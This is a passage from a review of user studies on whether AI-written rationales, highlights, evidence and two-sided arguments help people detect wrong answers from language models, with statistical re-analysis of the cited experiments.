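The figure of 18% sounds worse than it is, because a rationale can only correct people who start out wrong. On the yes-or-no questions, 20% of GPT-3's rationales were useful and 26% were not. So people were wrong beforehand on at most 46% of the questions, and the rationales corrected at least 44% of those mistakes. Afterwards people were right on 74% of the questions, compared with 60% for GPT-3, so they can't simply have adopted its answers. These results may overstate the benefit of rationales, because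 a majority of five tends to be more accurate than one reader. Also, no group answered twice without a rationale, and some people might have corrected themselves anyway.

Rationales also misled people. One question was whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, better known as Ja Rule. People wrongly answered yes after reading in the rationale that Atkins had recorded with 50 Cent and had a reputation as a good friend.

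Even a useful rationale could be false. The one about Al Capone put the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s and Capone's birth in 1888. Both dates are wrong (the movement flourished in the 1920s and Capone was born in 1899), but they support the right answer, which was "yes". A reader who knew the history might well have rejected the rationale. A rationale can therefore correct a person's answer without helping that person check it.

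The team also asked which of eight properties made rationales useful. These included correct grammar, true statements, brevity, new information and leaking the answer. No single property mattered much. After conversion from the published log odds, a concise rationale had about a 37% chance of being useful and a wordy one about 33%. New information on its own was associated with a slightly lower chance, 33% with it and 37% without. The most helpful pair of properties was correct grammar and a leaked answer, although the estimate was very uncertain. When a rationale had six of the eight properties, including truth, brevity and new information, its chance of being useful rose to about 53%.

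One might put little weight on these figures, because the raters often disagreed about whether a rationale had a given property. A more solid finding is that a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its rationales. The T5 model trained on the whole dataset answered the most yes-or-no questions correctly (67%) but wrote the fewest useful rationales (15%).

### ChatGPT-5 and the law school test

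The best evidence for this view comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, in which Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave ten LSAT questions to 80 students in four groups of 20. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers. One group saw nothing else, the second also saw ChatGPT-5's rationales, the third saw the probability it gave each option, and the fourth read human-written rationales from the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Students earned 10 shekels for each right answer, with a minimum payment of 20 shekels.

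The researchers checked ChatGPT-5's answers beforehand and picked ten fairly hard questions, six that it got right and four that it got wrong. They counted an error as corrected only if the student rejected ChatGPT-5's answer and chose the right option.

| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
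| Human-written rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Accuracy combines the two middle columns in proportion to how often ChatGPT-5 was right. For the group that read its rationales:

0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 53.5% + 19.0% = 72.5%

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's rationales more often agreed with it when it was right and corrected it when it was wrong, as defenders of rationales would predict. Each group gave 200 answers, 120 to questions that ChatGPT-5 got right and 80 to questions it got wrong. Students with the rationales gave 145 right answers, while students who saw only its answers gave 97. Of the 48 extra right answers, 32 came from agreeing with ChatGPT-5 when it was right and 16 from correcting it when it was wrong. Persuasion could therefore explain most of the gain, but persuasion alone would have reduced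 the number of corrections, which rose from 22 to 38. Students with the rationales still failed to correct more than half of the errors.

The evidence for the extra corrections is weaker than it looks. Cohen and colleagues report the same result, H(3) = 22.30, for both corrections and accuracy on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ by more than chance would explain. Two different measures are very unlikely to give identical values, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

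The counts suggest that the mistake is in the result for corrections. The four groups corrected 38, 29, 22 and 28 errors out of 80, and a chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance. The test is rough because it treats several answers from one student as independent. The differences in accuracy are much larger, and the group with ChatGPT-5's rationales was significantly more accurate than each of the others. The experiment is good evidence that these rationales made students more accurate, but only suggestive evidence that they helped students catch errors.

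### What did the students read?

Cohen and colleagues don't explain how a rationale for a wrong answer exposed the error. Students might have spotted a bad inference or noticed that the text didn't fit the question. The paper doesn't go through the four wrong answers, although the central claim of people who defend rationales is that rationales expose errors.

The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on each of the four options, saying what the option meant and how it related to the argument, and to give its confidence in each. The researchers showed the explanations unedited, so students may have read about all four options, including the right one. That would help students who had rejected ChatGPT-5's choice and still had to pick from the other three. Many of Bansal and colleagues' participants may have got stuck at that point. If so, some of the benefit came from covering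 all four options, and a shorter text defending only ChatGPT-5's answer might have helped much less.

The poor result for probabilities is simpler to explain. ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen option a very high probability whether or not that option was right, so students could rarely use the numbers to spot a mistake.

### Why the puzzles came out differently

The picture puzzles gave much less support to the view that rationales help. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and people choose the panel that completes the pattern. In the three-stage study, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

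A second study divided 100 people into five groups. One group worked without AI, and the other four saw the AI's answer alone or with a rationale, a heatmap or probabilities. People without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference among them. People who read rationales agreed with 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of the four, while people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences in corrections narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), but they suggest that the rationales persuaded people more than they helped them check the answers.

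Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit verbal problems. An LSAT question is already an argument in words, whereas a reader has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture before checking it. This is plausible, but the model and the prompt changed along with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from another company, wrote the rationales for the puzzles. It had solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the first study, and the researchers sometimes had to tell it how many shapes there were because it miscounted them. They also asked it to explain only its best choice, in three or four lines. A weaker model or a narrower prompt could explain the poor result as well as the pictures could.

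### Has the 2021 result been reversed?

The two LSAT experiments differ in too many ways to show that rationales failed in 2021 because they were poor and succeeded in 2026 because a strong model wrote them. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 online workers in each group, told them after every question whether they were right, and compared rationales with a confidence figure. Cohen and colleagues had 20 students in each group, a different model and only ten questions. With so few questions, one or two mistakes by ChatGPT-5 that were unusually easy to spot could have raised the correction rate considerably.

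The 2026 experiment also had no group that answered the LSAT questions without AI. Only the students who read ChatGPT-5's rationales beat its own score of 60%, but they might have scored as well alone, so the result doesn't establish complementary performance. The students who saw only ChatGPT-5's answers would have done better by accepting every one, which suggests that they found the questions hard or didn't trust the model much.

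Both experiments used the human-written rationales, and their results for these roughly agree. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit over showing the model's confidence. Cohen and colleagues found somewhat higher accuracy with the rationales than without them, but report no significant advantage. So the newer experiment doesn't contradict the older finding about these rationales, but it shows that another kind of text can do much better, at least with these students and questions.

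*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* is a useful comparison because it also used difficult exam questions and a fairly recent model. Its 125 participants had finished high school and judged DeepSeek R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and most people could not have solved the problems themselves. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and acceptance rates.

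| Shown with DeepSeek R1's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 75% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |

The paper concludes that these explanations persuade without informing. Its results are slightly more favorable than that, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, and d′ rose from about 0.2 to between 0.5 and 0.6. But with 25 people in each group, that improvement could be due to chance. Neither of these one-sided explanations reduced the share of wrong answers people accepted. Showing people arguments both for and against the answer did reduce it, to about 47%. The study therefore somewhat supports the claim that explanations can help people catch errors, but not the claim that a rationale defending the answer does.

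### Training models to write better rationales

If the quality of a rationale matters, developers could train models to write rationales that lead people to good decisions. In an early attempt, Joshi and colleagues rewarded T5 for rationales that helped another model answer related questions. The share of useful rationales rose from 15% to 17%, and the share that left people with a wrong answer fell from 44% to 40%, but T5's own accuracy dropped by two percentage points.

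Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, used people's actual decisions as training data. Volunteers read short texts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 gave them a list of things to look for, but no recommended answer. Across 21,000 decisions, the volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The models tended to list signs of human authorship even when an AI had written the text.

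The team then trained a small model to predict how people would decide after reading a given explanation. It was far from perfect: shown two explanations of the same text, it picked the more helpful one 64% of the time. They used its predictions to train Qwen 3.6, a model with publicly available weights, with this reward:

reward = log(predicted probability that a reader decides correctly)

The logarithm penalizes explanations especially heavily when they are likely to mislead almost everyone. In a new experiment, people given the resulting explanations were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, over eight percentage points more than with any other method tested, including training on human preferences. In a similar experiment, people guessed a politician's party from a speech and were right an estimated 61.7% of the time.

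This is good evidence that developers can improve explanations by training on decisions. Training on human approval can make explanations worse, because people may approve of a convincing one even when the answer is wrong. But Shu and colleagues didn't study question answering, and their participants had no answer from the system to accept or reject. Language models are also good at recognising AI-written text, so an explanation that led readers to the model's verdict without stating it would raise the readers' accuracy too. To show that training on decisions helps people catch errors, an experiment would have to report how accurate they are on the cases the model gets wrong.

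## The view that an explanation helps only if it makes checking cheaper

A third group of researchers thinks an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the reader check the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take. They care less about how good the text is than about how much work it leaves for the reader. Defenders of rationales, by contrast, want rationales with more facts and clearer steps.

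Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed this view to reconcile experiments that seemed to contradict each other. They claim that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either alone only to the extent that the person can use them to check whether the AI's answer is correct. The claim covers single decisions, so explanations may still help engineers debug a model or regulators audit one.

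### From mazes to questions

The main example for this view is a maze. A person has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI answers yes. If the AI gives only its answer, the person can accept it, ignore it or solve the maze. Accepting it gives the person the AI's accuracy, while ignoring it or solving the maze leaves them with their own. But if the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. They can then accept the answer when the path is valid and solve only the mazes where it fails. Together, the person and the AI can be more accurate than either one alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

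Many problems in computer science are like this. It can take exponentially long to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring takes only one look at each link.

The maze also shows that a check can confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the suggested path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but a valid one may exist elsewhere, so a reader who finds the fault still doesn't know the answer.

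Some questions are like the maze, in that the explanation lets the reader check the answer. If a system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader needs to read only that sentence. Highlights in a film review look much the same, but the reader can't confirm the system's verdict without reading the rest of the review. For example, a system might call a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld conclude that the type of explanation matters little, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision.

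People who hold this view expect most explanations to fail in one of two ways. Some explanations give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so they don't expose the error. Others give a bad reason for a correct answer, so a careful reader may reject the answer or have to check it from scratch.

Even perfect checking has limits, because people who reject a wrong answer still have to find the right one themselves. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels 10% of pictures correctly, with explanations that let anyone see whether a label is right. A person who labels 80% of pictures correctly alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, with the AI's help. A person who labels 50% correctly alone would reach 55%. Readers of LSAT rationales also had to find the right answer themselves after rejecting an option.

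### When checking is worth the effort

People often accept answers that they could have checked. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them, perhaps without noticing, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the effort. They don't attribute this behavior to a fixed weakness of human thinking.

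A small formula captures a simple version of the idea. Suppose a right answer is worth v to the reader, the system is right with frequency p, and checking costs c and always leads to the right answer. Accepting without checking then earns p × v on average, while checking earns v − c. Checking pays only if

c < (1 − p) × v

If a right answer is worth 20 cents and the system is right 70% of the time, checking is worthwhile when the effort costs the reader less than 6 cents. If the system is right 95% of the time, the limit drops to one cent. An explanation affects whether the reader checks only if it brings the cost of checking from above the limit to below it. Readers check very easy questions anyway, and they won't check a hard one if following the explanation is only slightly easier than solving the problem.

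Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. Explanations reduced people's overreliance on the AI when the mazes were harder but made no difference when they were easy. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and so did higher pay for right answers. The researchers suspect that many earlier experiments, such as Bansal and colleagues' test of rationales, found no benefit because using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

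If Fok and Weld are right, some overreliance is sensible. They describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person should accept the AI's answers, but the usual definition counts accepting a wrong one as overreliance. They would rather ask whether the person relied on whoever was more likely to be right, given what the person knew.

### Explanations designed for checking

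Researchers were building explanations to make checking easier before anyone had set out the theory. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) divided the check into small steps. Their explanations mark the sentence that contains the answer and link phrases in the question to phrases in that sentence that refer to the same thing. The reader then judges whether the rest of the sentence answers the rest of the question.

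For example, someone asks who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, and the system answers Hayao Miyazaki. The passage names Miyazaki as the film's writer and director, and Diana Wynne Jones as the author of the novel. Once the explanation links the film in the question to the film in the passage's first sentence, the reader can see that the novelist is not the answer.

To test the format, the team showed 354 people answers to real Google queries, each with a Wikipedia passage. Fifty answers were right and 50 were errors by a neural network of the time. The right answers were ones the network had failed to give, so they were hard cases too. The researchers made the explanations by hand to simulate a system that reasons in this way, and told people that the system was wrong about half the time. In the table, the first figure for wrong answers and the d′ values are calculated from the published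 percentages.

| Shown with the passage and answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 90.4% | 44.6% | 67.5% | 1.17 |
| Key sentence highlighted | 92.4% | 47.1% | 69.7% | 1.36 |
| Key sentence and linked phrases | 90.6% | 49.7% | 70.2% | 1.31 |

The full explanation helped people catch about five more wrong answers in a hundred, and the statistical evidence for this is fairly good. The evidence that the highlighted sentence alone helped is weaker, but it did as well as the full explanation at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The linked phrases seem mainly to have made people a little more sceptical. Everyone remained too trusting, accepting more than 70% of the answers after hearing that about half were wrong. Lamm and colleagues reported accuracy but not time, so their study can't show whether the explanations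 made checking take less effort.

Two years later, another team did measure time. A quoted sentence is often hard to check because it depends on the text around it. For example, the sentence that answers the question of who revived Eshmun names only "the grieving goddess". The system in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) adds "[Astarte]" after those words, then highlights the part of the passage it needs and answers from that part alone.

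The test used 470 questions from QuoRef, a reading-comprehension dataset, with answers from fine-tuned versions of mT5, a Google language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each question received 18 ratings in each of three conditions: the plain passage, the passage with highlights, and the passage with highlights and bracketed notes. People rated questions in batches of five, and a batch with plain passages took a median of 322 seconds. Highlights saved about 21 seconds (roughly 7%), and highlights with notes saved about 36 seconds (roughly 11%).

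Accuracy also rose. The log odds of a correct judgement increased by 0.24 with highlights and by 0.16 with highlights and notes. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 75% of the time with highlights and 73% with both. The two kinds of rationale did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy, so the notes may have added nothing.

These results fit the view well. Because half the answers were wrong, explanations that only persuaded people would have made them faster but not more accurate. People saved only a little time, perhaps because they still had the whole passage in front of them and read much of it anyway. Eisenstein and colleagues estimated a single effect for right and wrong answers together, so their estimate doesn't show how much overreliance fell.

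### The same words, heard and read

The experiment by González and colleagues is a neater test because it varied the effort of using an explanation but not the wording. The system, a 2020 model that searched Wikipedia, gave the same paragraph of evidence to listeners and to readers. Listeners judged 70.4% of answers correctly and readers 77.6%. The paragraph took 30 to 40 seconds to hear. Nearly 65% of listeners found it too long, while over 85% of readers thought the length was right.

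Listeners did about five points better with a single sentence, which took about 15 seconds, than with a paragraph. Readers did slightly worse with the sentence, but that difference could be due to chance. It makes sense that listeners would benefit more from the shorter version, because they have to take in the words in order, while readers can skip ahead or go back to a detail.

A short explanation can still take effort to use. The researchers also wrote summaries that packed the main facts of the paragraph into the length of one sentence. Listeners who heard these reached 71.3%, which was not significantly better than those who heard only the system's confidence. More listeners found the summary long than found the quoted sentence long, although both took the same time. The summaries probably gave them too many facts to hold in mind at once.

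The easier formats also helped people catch errors. People who heard only a confidence figure accepted 40% of wrong answers. That share fell to 34% with a spoken sentence, 32% with a written sentence and 30% with a written paragraph. The spoken paragraph and the summary did not reduce it significantly.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit, though, because the researchers removed questions that the system answered correctly but with evidence that didn't support the answer. In real use, careful readers may reject these correct answers, which is one of the two failures that Fok and Weld expect.

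Some people also made mistakes when checking should have been very easy. In one case, the system answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams and quoted a sentence that gives 30 as the total for two leagues. Many people accepted this answer, although the same sentence gives the correct number, 15 per league. Cases like this, where the evidence repeats words from the question, accounted for 30 to 35% of errors.

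### When a fact is missing

Evidence can support an answer but leave out what the reader needs to check it. Suppose a system is asked which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*, and it answers Alicia Vikander and shows a paragraph about the film. The paragraph confirms that she was in it, but only readers who already know that Vikander is Swedish can see the mistake.

In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people get the missing fact. The answers came from BERT, a 2018 language model, and each of the 95 participants saw seven right answers and three wrong ones. People accepted 61% of the wrong answers when they saw one paragraph, and 47% when a second paragraph supplied the missing background. They accepted about 88% of the right answers either way, so their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose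 from about 0.90 to 1.25. The source links below Theta's replies and the retrieved passages in Si and colleagues' fact-checking study also gave people something to check an answer against.

A second paragraph gives people more to read, but without it they would have had to know Vikander's nationality or look it up. Whether it makes checking easier depends on how the effort of reading it compares with that of the easiest other way of finding out.

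Another group saw useful background for some questions and related but useless background for others. They accepted 93% of right answers with the useful paragraphs and 74% with the useless ones, which counts against the idea that any extra text makes an answer more convincing. But the useful paragraphs came from the dataset, and the researchers knew in advance that they contained the missing facts. A real system would have to find such paragraphs, and might fail on the same questions it gets wrong.

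One result is hard to reconcile with the cost-benefit account. Goyal and colleagues highlighted the important sentences for a fourth group, which should have made checking easier. People still accepted 46% of wrong answers, almost the same share as without highlights. Perhaps people could already find the two facts without highlights but failed to combine them.

### Faster reading, more missed errors

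Highlighted Chain of Thought is a harder case for this view, because it made people faster but worse at catching errors. The model repeats the question with its key facts tagged, then tags the same facts in its reasoning. Readers see these facts highlighted in matching colours in the question and the answer. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) hoped this would make checking faster and more accurate.

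In one study, 63 students each judged ten answers from language models released in 2024. The questions covered arithmetic and reading comprehension, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the reasoning with highlights, and the others saw the same text without them. Students had two minutes per question and could not use scratch paper.

| | Plain reasoning | Highlighted reasoning |
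|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.38 s | 47.26 s |
| Judged correctly when the model was right | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Judged correctly when the model was wrong | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| d′ (calculated) | 1.39 | 1.14 |

Students with highlights were about 24% faster. They accepted more right answers, but overreliance rose from about 28% to 45%, and they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

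The highlights can still raise overall accuracy if the model is right often enough. They add 5.66 percentage points on right answers and cost 17.38 on wrong ones, so the two effects cancel out when

5.66 × p = 17.38 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 17.38 ÷ 23.04, or about 75.4%. Above that accuracy, people judge more answers correctly with highlights than without.

However, when a model is right that often, people could do nearly as well by accepting every answer, and at 77.9% and above they would do at least as well as by judging highlighted answers. So people with highlights do better than both people without them and people who accept everything only when the model's accuracy is between 75.4% and 77.9%.

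Whether the highlights help also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, people with the highlights reject about 51 fewer right answers but accept about 17 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the highlights do more harm than good, even with a model this accurate.

These calculations are rough. If the published margins are standard deviations across students and the two groups were about equal in size, the loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, but the gain on right answers is only about 0.9 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. If the true gain were zero, the highlights would never raise accuracy. If it were twice as large as measured, the break-even point would fall to about 61%.

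The scoring is also flawed, because when students ran out of time, the researchers recorded them as having judged the answer incorrect. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. That would raise their score on incorrect answers and lower it on correct ones, even if they checked no better than students with highlights.

Nguyen and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that highlights would make people 3.33 points more accurate on average across 17 datasets. The models are right at least 80% of the time on most of these datasets. On SpartQA, a set of spatial puzzles on which the models were less accurate, they estimate a loss of about two points. Their comparison also assumes that the model is more accurate when it uses the highlighting method, so not all of the estimated gain comes from readers judging answers better.

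Their examples suggest why people missed errors. One question asked how many field goals an American football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage described a 46-yard kick and a 19-yard kick, and later a 37-yard kick that ended the game. The model highlighted the first two and answered "two". Readers could quickly check the highlighted kicks against the passage, but they had to read the unhighlighted text to find the third. In another example, the model took the right numbers from the question but miscalculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

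In both cases the highlights made it easy to confirm that the model had used real facts, but didn't help people see whether it had used all the relevant facts or calculated correctly. Some students may have done only the easy check and assumed it was enough.

### Could an experiment prove the view wrong?

Supporters can reply that the highlights made the text easier to read but did not make the answer easier to verify. That is plausible, and the football example supports it. But if they decide whether an explanation made verification easier only after learning whether it helped, their view becomes true by definition and no result could count against it.

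Fok and Weld admit that their theory "may appear self-evident", and their evidence doesn't fully remove that worry. They list 29 results from earlier studies and mark whether each explanation allowed verification and whether it led to complementary performance. All five explanations that allowed verification led to complementary performance. Of the 24 that didn't allow it, only three led to complementary performance, and in those cases people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

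Fok and Weld's judgments of which explanations allowed verification match the results perfectly, but they made those judgments when the results were already known. At least one of the five successes is also doubtful, because González and colleagues had no group that answered the questions without the system. Their experiment therefore can't show that people and the system together do better than people alone. Another success came from a trivia game in which players saw evidence for the computer's guesses.

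The LSAT experiments show how easily the argument can become circular. Fok and Weld classified the human-written LSAT rationales as not allowing verification. Cohen and colleagues later found that ChatGPT-5's rationales for the same kind of question made students much more accurate. A supporter of the view could say that these rationales must have reduced the effort of checking. But nobody measured that effort, so the only evidence for the claim would be the result it is supposed to explain.

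The theory makes some testable predictions. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where people have to say which exit is closest. If the AI draws the shortest path to only one exit, people still don't know whether another is closer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation won't lead to complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest path to all three exits will.

A multiple-choice question has a similar structure, because an argument for option B gives the reader little information about C and D. So a rationale that covers every option, as ChatGPT-5's did for the LSAT questions, should help more than one that supports only the system's choice. A fair test would use the same model and questions and change only how many options the rationale covers.

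### Measuring the cost of checking

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need to measure how much effort checking takes separately from the decisions they want to predict. One possible measure is how much money an explanation is worth to people. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated this in their last maze experiment by adapting cognitive effort discounting, a method from psychology. People valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand and when the maze was harder. But this value could also include feeling reassured. People in the 2021 LSAT experiment liked having explanations that did not make them more accurate, and they might have paid for them too.

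Fok and Weld draw on a 1986 study by the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, which found that a group can solve a maths problem even if only one member has the answer, as long as that member can show the others why it is right. When an answer is harder to demonstrate, more members need to have it before the group gets it right. Researchers could also measure how much an explanation helps by giving one member of a group the system's answer and explanation, then counting how often the group accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

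The most direct measure is probably how long people take to check answers at a fixed level of accuracy. Researchers could pay one group well for every correct judgement, set no time limit, and record how long people need to reach, say, 90% accuracy with and without an explanation. The difference is the time the explanation saves. They would have to measure it separately for right and wrong answers, because an explanation can make one easier to check and not the other. A second group would then see the same answers under ordinary conditions and choose whether to check them. If the view is right, overreliance in the second group should fall most for the explanations that saved the first group the most time on wrong answers.

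Time is hard to interpret unless accuracy is held fixed. The students who saw highlighted reasoning were 15 seconds faster, but they may have checked less. If people who must reach 90% accuracy take just as long to judge wrong answers with highlights as without, then the highlights don't make those errors easier to catch, and the students' result doesn't count against the view. If they take much less time with highlights, but people who are free to skip the check still accept more wrong answers, that would count against the view.

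## The view that people should see arguments for and against the answer

A rationale that supports an answer usually leaves out whatever counts against it. If the answer is wrong, readers have to think of the objection themselves. Advocates of contrastive explanations want the system to include the objection in the same static text as the case for the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compares this to peer review, in which reviewers describe a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides whether to accept it.

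Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed "evaluative AI" in 2023. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Show me the evidence* as an approach in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer and recommends none of them.

A case against the answer may help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may only make them doubt both. Either effect reduces overreliance. In an early test, Bansal and colleagues added an argument for the AI's second choice and found no significant gain in accuracy over showing the AI's confidence.

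### ChatGPT on both sides of a claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in the summer of 2023. Participants judged whether claims were true or false, a fact-checking task that is close to answering a yes-or-no question.

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset whose contributors used Wikipedia to write claims that would fool other people. Half were true, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Eighty online workers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each with no time limit. One group saw only the claim. A second also got ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program. A third got ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those paragraphs, and a fourth got both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth, the contrastive group, read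 two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. Si and colleagues report people's accuracy separately for these claims and for the rest.

| Shown with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
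| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, counts every judgement that matched ChatGPT's verdict as acceptance, even in the groups that never saw the verdict.

People with the single explanation judged 74% of claims correctly overall, compared with 73% for people with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 59% for people without help. They took about one minute per claim, while people with the paragraphs took two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with the single explanation agreed with it 65% of the time.

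Arguments for both sides significantly reduced agreement with ChatGPT when it was wrong, to 44%. They also significantly reduced agreement when it was right, from 87% to 73%. The d′ values are almost the same with one argument or two, so the second argument seems to have made people more doubtful without making them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. Compared with a single explanation, arguments for both sides cost 14 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and gained 21 when it was wrong. The two effects cancel out when

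14 × p = 21 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 60%. ChatGPT was right more often than that, so people with both arguments did slightly worse overall, at about 69%. They also did no better than people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs, and Si and colleagues conclude that reading the paragraphs is still the more reliable way to check a claim.

ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims, so each group made only about 70 judgements on those claims. People who saw both arguments never saw ChatGPT's own verdict, so some of the drop in overreliance may come from hiding the verdict rather than from showing both arguments. A group that saw both arguments and the verdict would have separated the two effects.

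### How people chose between the arguments

In 41.8% of the written comments, people said they had gone with the stronger argument. In another 26.9%, they said that both texts supported the same answer. ChatGPT had sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, or had included facts that undermined its argument. For example, one false claim mentioned "the only verified original sled prop" from *Citizen Kane*, but according to both texts there was more than one.

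Some of the arguments for the wrong side were absurd. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against this claim by saying that there must have been several visits because people had proposed future missions, and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13.

Other arguments left readers unable to tell which side was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting text also ranked him third, while the opposing text ranked him fifth. This shows readers which fact to look up, but without a source they have to guess which text is wrong.

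Part of the benefit in 2023 therefore came from ChatGPT defending false claims badly. A more capable model would make fewer of the mistakes that readers could use as clues, but it might also write better objections to wrong answers. It is hard to predict which change would matter more.

### Science problems that most readers couldn't solve

The DeepSeek R1 experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used newer models and harder questions. Each participant judged answers to eight engineering exam problems. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were selected at random. Participants earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

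Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a post-hoc explanation by DeepSeek V3, or a two-sided explanation by V3. V3 could use up to 250 words to argue for the answer and, in the two-sided version, another 250 to argue against it. Unlike Si and colleagues, the researchers showed the system's answer to everyone.

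| Shown with R1's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | Tendency to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The two right-hand columns are calculations from the published acceptance rates, not results from the paper. The tendency to accept is the average of the two z values. (Some acceptance rates differ by about a point from those that the paper's accuracy figures imply, because its tables don't quite agree.)

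People who read the trace distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well (d′ = 0.57) as people who read the two-sided explanation (d′ = 0.54). The acceptance rates therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation truly helped people do this. The trace made people more willing to accept answers in general, while people who read the two-sided explanation were almost exactly as willing as those who saw only the answer.

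People who read the summary accepted more right answers (66.0%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0%) than the group with the answer alone. People who read the trace did too, by a very small margin. However, the paper also describes the two-sided group as the only one that did.

The paper also bases an argument on false trust, its term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was lowest when people saw arguments for and against the answer, at 40.9%, but it was nearly as low with the trace, at 41.9%. All four explanations reduced it from the 47.3% found when people saw the answer alone.

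### What the regressions add

The paper's own regressions, which allow for differences between people and between problems, also show a tie between the trace and two-sided groups. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.01 times as high with the trace as with both sides (p = 0.93). With the answer alone, they were 0.72 times as high as with both sides (p = 0.03).

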